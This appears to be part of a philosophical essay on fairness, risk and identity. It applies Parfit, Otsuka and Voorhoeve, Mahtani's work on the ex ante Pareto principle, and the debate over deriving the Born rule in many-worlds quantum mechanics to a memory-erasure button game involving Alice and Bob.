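The philosopher Larry Temkin compares two unequal societies. In one, the family you are born into determines your position in life, and in the other, a lottery held at birth does. Temkin thinks the second is less unfair. A newborn knows equally little about its future in both, so its ignorance can't explain the difference. Defending button 2 on these grounds therefore requires an actual lottery, or a second round in which Bob has his turn to win.

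### Trading harms within a life and between lives

A person who gambles risks a loss for a possible gain that would also be hers. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) argued in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* that this makes a moral difference. They were criticizing the priority view, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, whether or not anyone else is better off.

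In one example from Parfit's reply, Tom is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80 on a scale of well-being. A stranger who can't consult him has to choose between two treatments in advance. One would raise him to 20 if he is at 10, and the other would raise him to 91 if he is at 80. The first has an expected benefit of 5 and the second 5.5, so the second is the better bet for Tom. In another example, Tom is definitely at 10 and another man, Ted, is at 80. The stranger can raise Tom by 10 or Ted by 11.

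| | Tom alone, at 10 or 80 | Tom at 10, Ted at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians | the larger benefit | the larger benefit |
| Priority view | the smaller benefit | the smaller benefit |
| Otsuka and Voorhoeve | the larger benefit | the smaller benefit |

Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that the utilitarian treats two people as if they were one, and that the defender of the priority view treats one person as if he were two. When Tom is alone, the stranger can tell him afterwards that she did the best she could for him. She can't say this to Tom if she helped Ted. (They set aside how Tom compares with the rest of the population. If he might be much worse off than other people, they accept that this could be a reason to give him the smaller benefit.)

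Parfit answers with a third case. One of the two men is at 10 and the other is at 80, but the stranger doesn't know which is which. The larger benefit is now the better bet for each of them, with expected values of 5.5 and 5, as before. But Otsuka thinks the stranger should help whoever is worse off. If she doesn't, and Tom turns out to be at 10, he won't be satisfied to hear that the larger benefit was the better bet for him. Parfit asks why Tom should accept the same answer when he is alone, since his prospects are identical in the two cases.

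This reply counts against the claim about one person. But Alice and Bob's situation is like Parfit's third case, in which one of two people will do worse and the chooser doesn't know which. Parfit and Otsuka agree that the chooser's ignorance doesn't turn the conflict between the two people into a gamble that one person takes for his own good.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey show why it is hard to capture the difference by looking only at results. Two children have impaired sight, which puts each at 0.8. In one case, a chance event will either cure the first child, raising him to 1, or make his sight worse. In the other case, the event will either cure the second child or harm the first. If the harm is 0.1, the cases look like this:

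| | Good luck | Bad luck | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both results affect the first child | first 1, second 0.8 | first 0.7, second 0.8 | first 0.85, second 0.8 |
| Each result affects a different child | first 0.8, second 1 | first 0.7, second 0.8 | first 0.75, second 0.9 |

In both cases, good luck leaves one child at 1 and the other at 0.8, and bad luck leaves one at 0.7 and the other at 0.8. A theory based only on these patterns has to treat the cases alike, even if it gives weight to inequality. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think a stranger could allow some risks in the first case that she should prevent in the second, where one child faces only the risk of harm. They explain this either by the unfairness of unequal chances or by what they call competing claims, where a person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she is relative to others.

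The single-round game resembles the second case, because Alice can only gain from button 2 and Bob can only lose. In the two-round game, pressing button 2 both times is easy to justify to Alice and Bob, because each person's gain and loss cancel out.

The wider dispute about equality and priority continues in O'Brien's *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off* (2026), which discusses a case of Otsuka's where one outcome intuitively seems better than another. The priority view can account for this judgement, but egalitarianism seems unable to.

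### How we describe the people

All these arguments refer to a person's prospects as if each person had just one set. Economists and philosophers often rely on the *ex ante* Pareto principle, that you should prefer a policy if it improves somebody's prospects and worsens nobody's. Mahtani argued in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) that this principle is not well defined, because someone's prospects can depend on how you describe her.

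A later paper, *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, gives the example of a doctor with one dose of medicine and two patients. She knows their first names, Alice and Belinda. She also knows that a Ms Smith has already arrived and a Ms Jones is running late, but not which surname belongs to which patient. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose 4 and no dose 0. If the doctor gives the full dose to whoever arrived first, Alice and Belinda each have prospects of 5, which is better than the 4 each would get from splitting it. But when the same two patients are identified by surname, Ms Smith has prospects of 10 and Ms Jones has 0, so splitting the dose is better for Ms Jones.

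A presser with amnesia can likewise describe the people in Dai's puzzle by name or by room. In the single round, the expected results are:

| | Alice | Bob | The person in this room | The person in the other room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both press 1 | −$9 | −$9 | −$9 | −$9 |
| Both press 2, even credence | +$10 | −$10 | $0 | $0 |
| Both press 2, 99% sure of being Bob | +$10 | −$10 | −$9.80 | +$9.80 |

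With an even credence, button 2 improves the prospects of the person in each room, so the principle seems to recommend it. But if the two people are identified by name instead of by room, button 2 makes Bob's prospects worse. With a credence of 0.99, button 2 no longer improves everyone's prospects even when they are identified by room, because the presser expects to lose and expects the person in the other room to win. That person expects the opposite, so one of them must be wrong.

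We might say that a policy is better if it improves everyone's prospects under at least one set of descriptions. Mahtani rejects this because it turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. An outsider who knows exactly who Alice and Bob are could toss a coin without looking at the result. She could call one of them "the heads person", meaning Alice if the coin landed heads and Bob if it landed tails, and call the other "the tails person". Under these descriptions, button 2 is worth $0 to each person and button 1 is worth −$9. She could use this method to justify any policy that raises the total, however badly it treats Bob.

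The presser's even credence plays the same role as the unseen coin. She has a better reason than the outsider to use her description, because she cares especially about the person in her own room. That may make button 2 the sensible choice for her, but it doesn't give her an answer to Bob, who can describe himself by name once the drug wears off.

Mahtani favors saying that one policy beats another only if it does better under every set of descriptions that picks out each person exactly once. By this test, neither button beats the other in the single round. Over two rounds, pressing 2 both times beats pressing 1 both times, because it is better for each person however we describe them.

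The stricter principle has a drawback, though. Suppose a vaccine would save ten people in a town and kill one, and nobody can tell in advance who they are. Every resident, described by name, has better prospects with the vaccine, but "the person it will kill" does not, so the principle no longer recommends it. *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle* (2024) also objects to the stricter principle. In *Names that contain multitudes*, Mahtani makes a more modest practical recommendation, that policymakers ask how else they could describe the people affected and whether this would change the decision.

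### Whether erasing someone's memory can produce consent

Nobody behind Rawls's veil actually agrees to anything, but in Dai's game Alice and Bob do lose their memories and press their buttons. Each button affects only the person who presses it, so Bob loses $10 by his own choice, not Alice's. There is therefore some truth in saying that he consented to the loss.

But when he chose, he had forgotten a fact that he knew an hour earlier and that would have led him to press button 1. Suppose a debtor secretly drugs himself and his creditor so that neither remembers who owes the other $100, and they agree to cancel the debt. Both think the deal is fair at the time. When the drug wears off, the creditor can still reasonably demand his money, because the debtor got him to agree by taking away the knowledge he needed to protect his interests.

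Alice and Bob volunteered, so their case is better than the creditor's, but how much better depends on what they volunteered for. If the experimenter explained the payoffs and then drew lots for the two roles, Bob accepted a gamble when he knew as much as anyone. If he already knew his role, he may have agreed to a small loss for the sake of the experiment. If he learned about the payoffs only after he had forgotten his name, his consent to the drug is not consent to a policy that costs him money so that Alice can win.

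A copy's consent raises a further difficulty, because the copy remembers giving it, but the person who gave it was the one who stood to benefit. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, imagines losing a leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A hospital offers to grow him a replacement by copying his other leg, and the risks are small enough to accept. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the copy's good leg, and leave the copy with none. When the copy complains, they show him the form he remembers signing, on which "he" accepted the risk of waking up like this.

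### When every outcome happens

Price uses this story to question how people should choose if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. On that interpretation, someone who bets on a measurement has one successor who wins and another who loses, in different branches. Physicists normally treat the weights the Born rule assigns to branches as probabilities, but it is unclear what they are probabilities of if every result occurs.

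The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1999 that decision theory could answer this. The philosopher David Wallace developed the idea into *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). Its central idea is a symmetry that we can put in four steps:

1. A measurement has two results, "up" and "down", with equal weights. One bet pays a prize on up and another pays the same prize on down.
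2. After paying, someone erases every trace of the result except the prize. Both bets now leave the world in the same state, with a prize in one branch and no prize in another branch of equal weight.
3. A chooser who cares only about how the world ends up must be indifferent between the bets, so she has to treat up and down as equally important.
4. If up has a weight of 2/3 and down 1/3, split the up branch into two branches of 1/3 each, with the same prize in both. If she doesn't mind the extra split, she has three equal branches, so up should count twice as much as down.

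The full proof needs more than this. An addition to *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) sorts the proof's assumptions into four about which acts are available, two general principles of rationality, and four specific to many worlds, and points out that the proof can be no more convincing than they are. A formal study, *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), suggested corrections to the derivation. Its sequel, *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018), examined the assumptions and denied that the result makes it rational for believers in many worlds to follow the Born rule.

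Greaves defends Deutsch's approach in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, arguing that the question to settle is how to act when you are about to make a measurement. On her account, the chooser knows she will have a successor in every branch, so she isn't uncertain about what will happen. The weights measure how much she should care about each successor. Greaves rejects counting all branches equally because the theory doesn't define how many there are.

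Price thinks this leaves out the reason we normally have for ignoring unlikely harms. Before an ordinary operation, you don't worry much about the possible patient who loses both legs, because you are confident he will never exist. On the many-worlds interpretation he does exist, and a low weight doesn't make his suffering less real. Greaves suggests that there is less of a low-weight successor, but Price can't see why this should make anyone care less about him.

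A chooser with many successors may care how a policy distributes gains and losses among them. Price suggests that she might reject a policy that lets any successor fall below some minimum if the others would gain only a modest advantage. She might also buy lottery tickets that are a bad bet by the Born weights, because most of her successors would lose only a little and one would certainly win the jackpot. Neither choice maximizes the weighted sum of her successors' utilities.

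Greaves answered that questions of distributive justice concern different people, while all of these successors are the chooser herself. Price replied that decision theory doesn't require you to care only about yourself. If you were arranging the future happiness of several children and then learned that you would be reincarnated as one of them, you could still want what was best for the whole group. He also pointed out that Wallace's argument has the chooser compare states of the whole world, as in steps 2 and 3 above. It would be awkward for Wallace to allow those comparisons while ruling out preferences about how the branches compare.

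One of Price's examples is less persuasive than the injured twin. He asks whether it is better to leave seven children $1,000 each, or to leave six of them $1,100 and the seventh $1,000. Many people would choose the equal division because they think the other is unjust. But the equal division leaves six children $100 poorer and the seventh no richer, and Parfit mentions a similar objection to valuing equality for its own sake. In the twin's case, the loss is real and the gain goes to someone else.

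*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent preprint, describes two relevant cases. In one, from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, a student wants to study both physics and history full-time, so she chooses by quantum coin toss and has one successor studying each. As with the two vaccines in Dai's game, adding up a separate value for each result can't represent what she wants, so Wallace's theory can't either. The preprint casts doubt on whether she should be satisfied, because each successor will miss one of the subjects.

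The other case comes from the physicist Sean Carroll, who believes in many worlds and accepts the Born rule. He argues that someone who has just lost a dollar has little reason to be happy that a successor in another branch won a million, because the two are now different people. This is consistent with using the weights before the measurement, when one person has a stake in all the branches. It also means the gamble looks different to the loser afterwards, as it does to the person with the torture button.

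Even if Wallace is right about branches, his argument doesn't extend to Alice and Bob. The 99 machines don't give Bob a greater quantum weight, and nobody's future included both people when the experiment began. The symmetry in step 2 also fails. If we exchange the prizes between two branches of equal weight and erase the record of the measurement, the world ends up in the same state. But exchanging Alice's winnings and Bob's loss changes who ends up richer and who ends up poorer, and they will know it as soon as their memories return.
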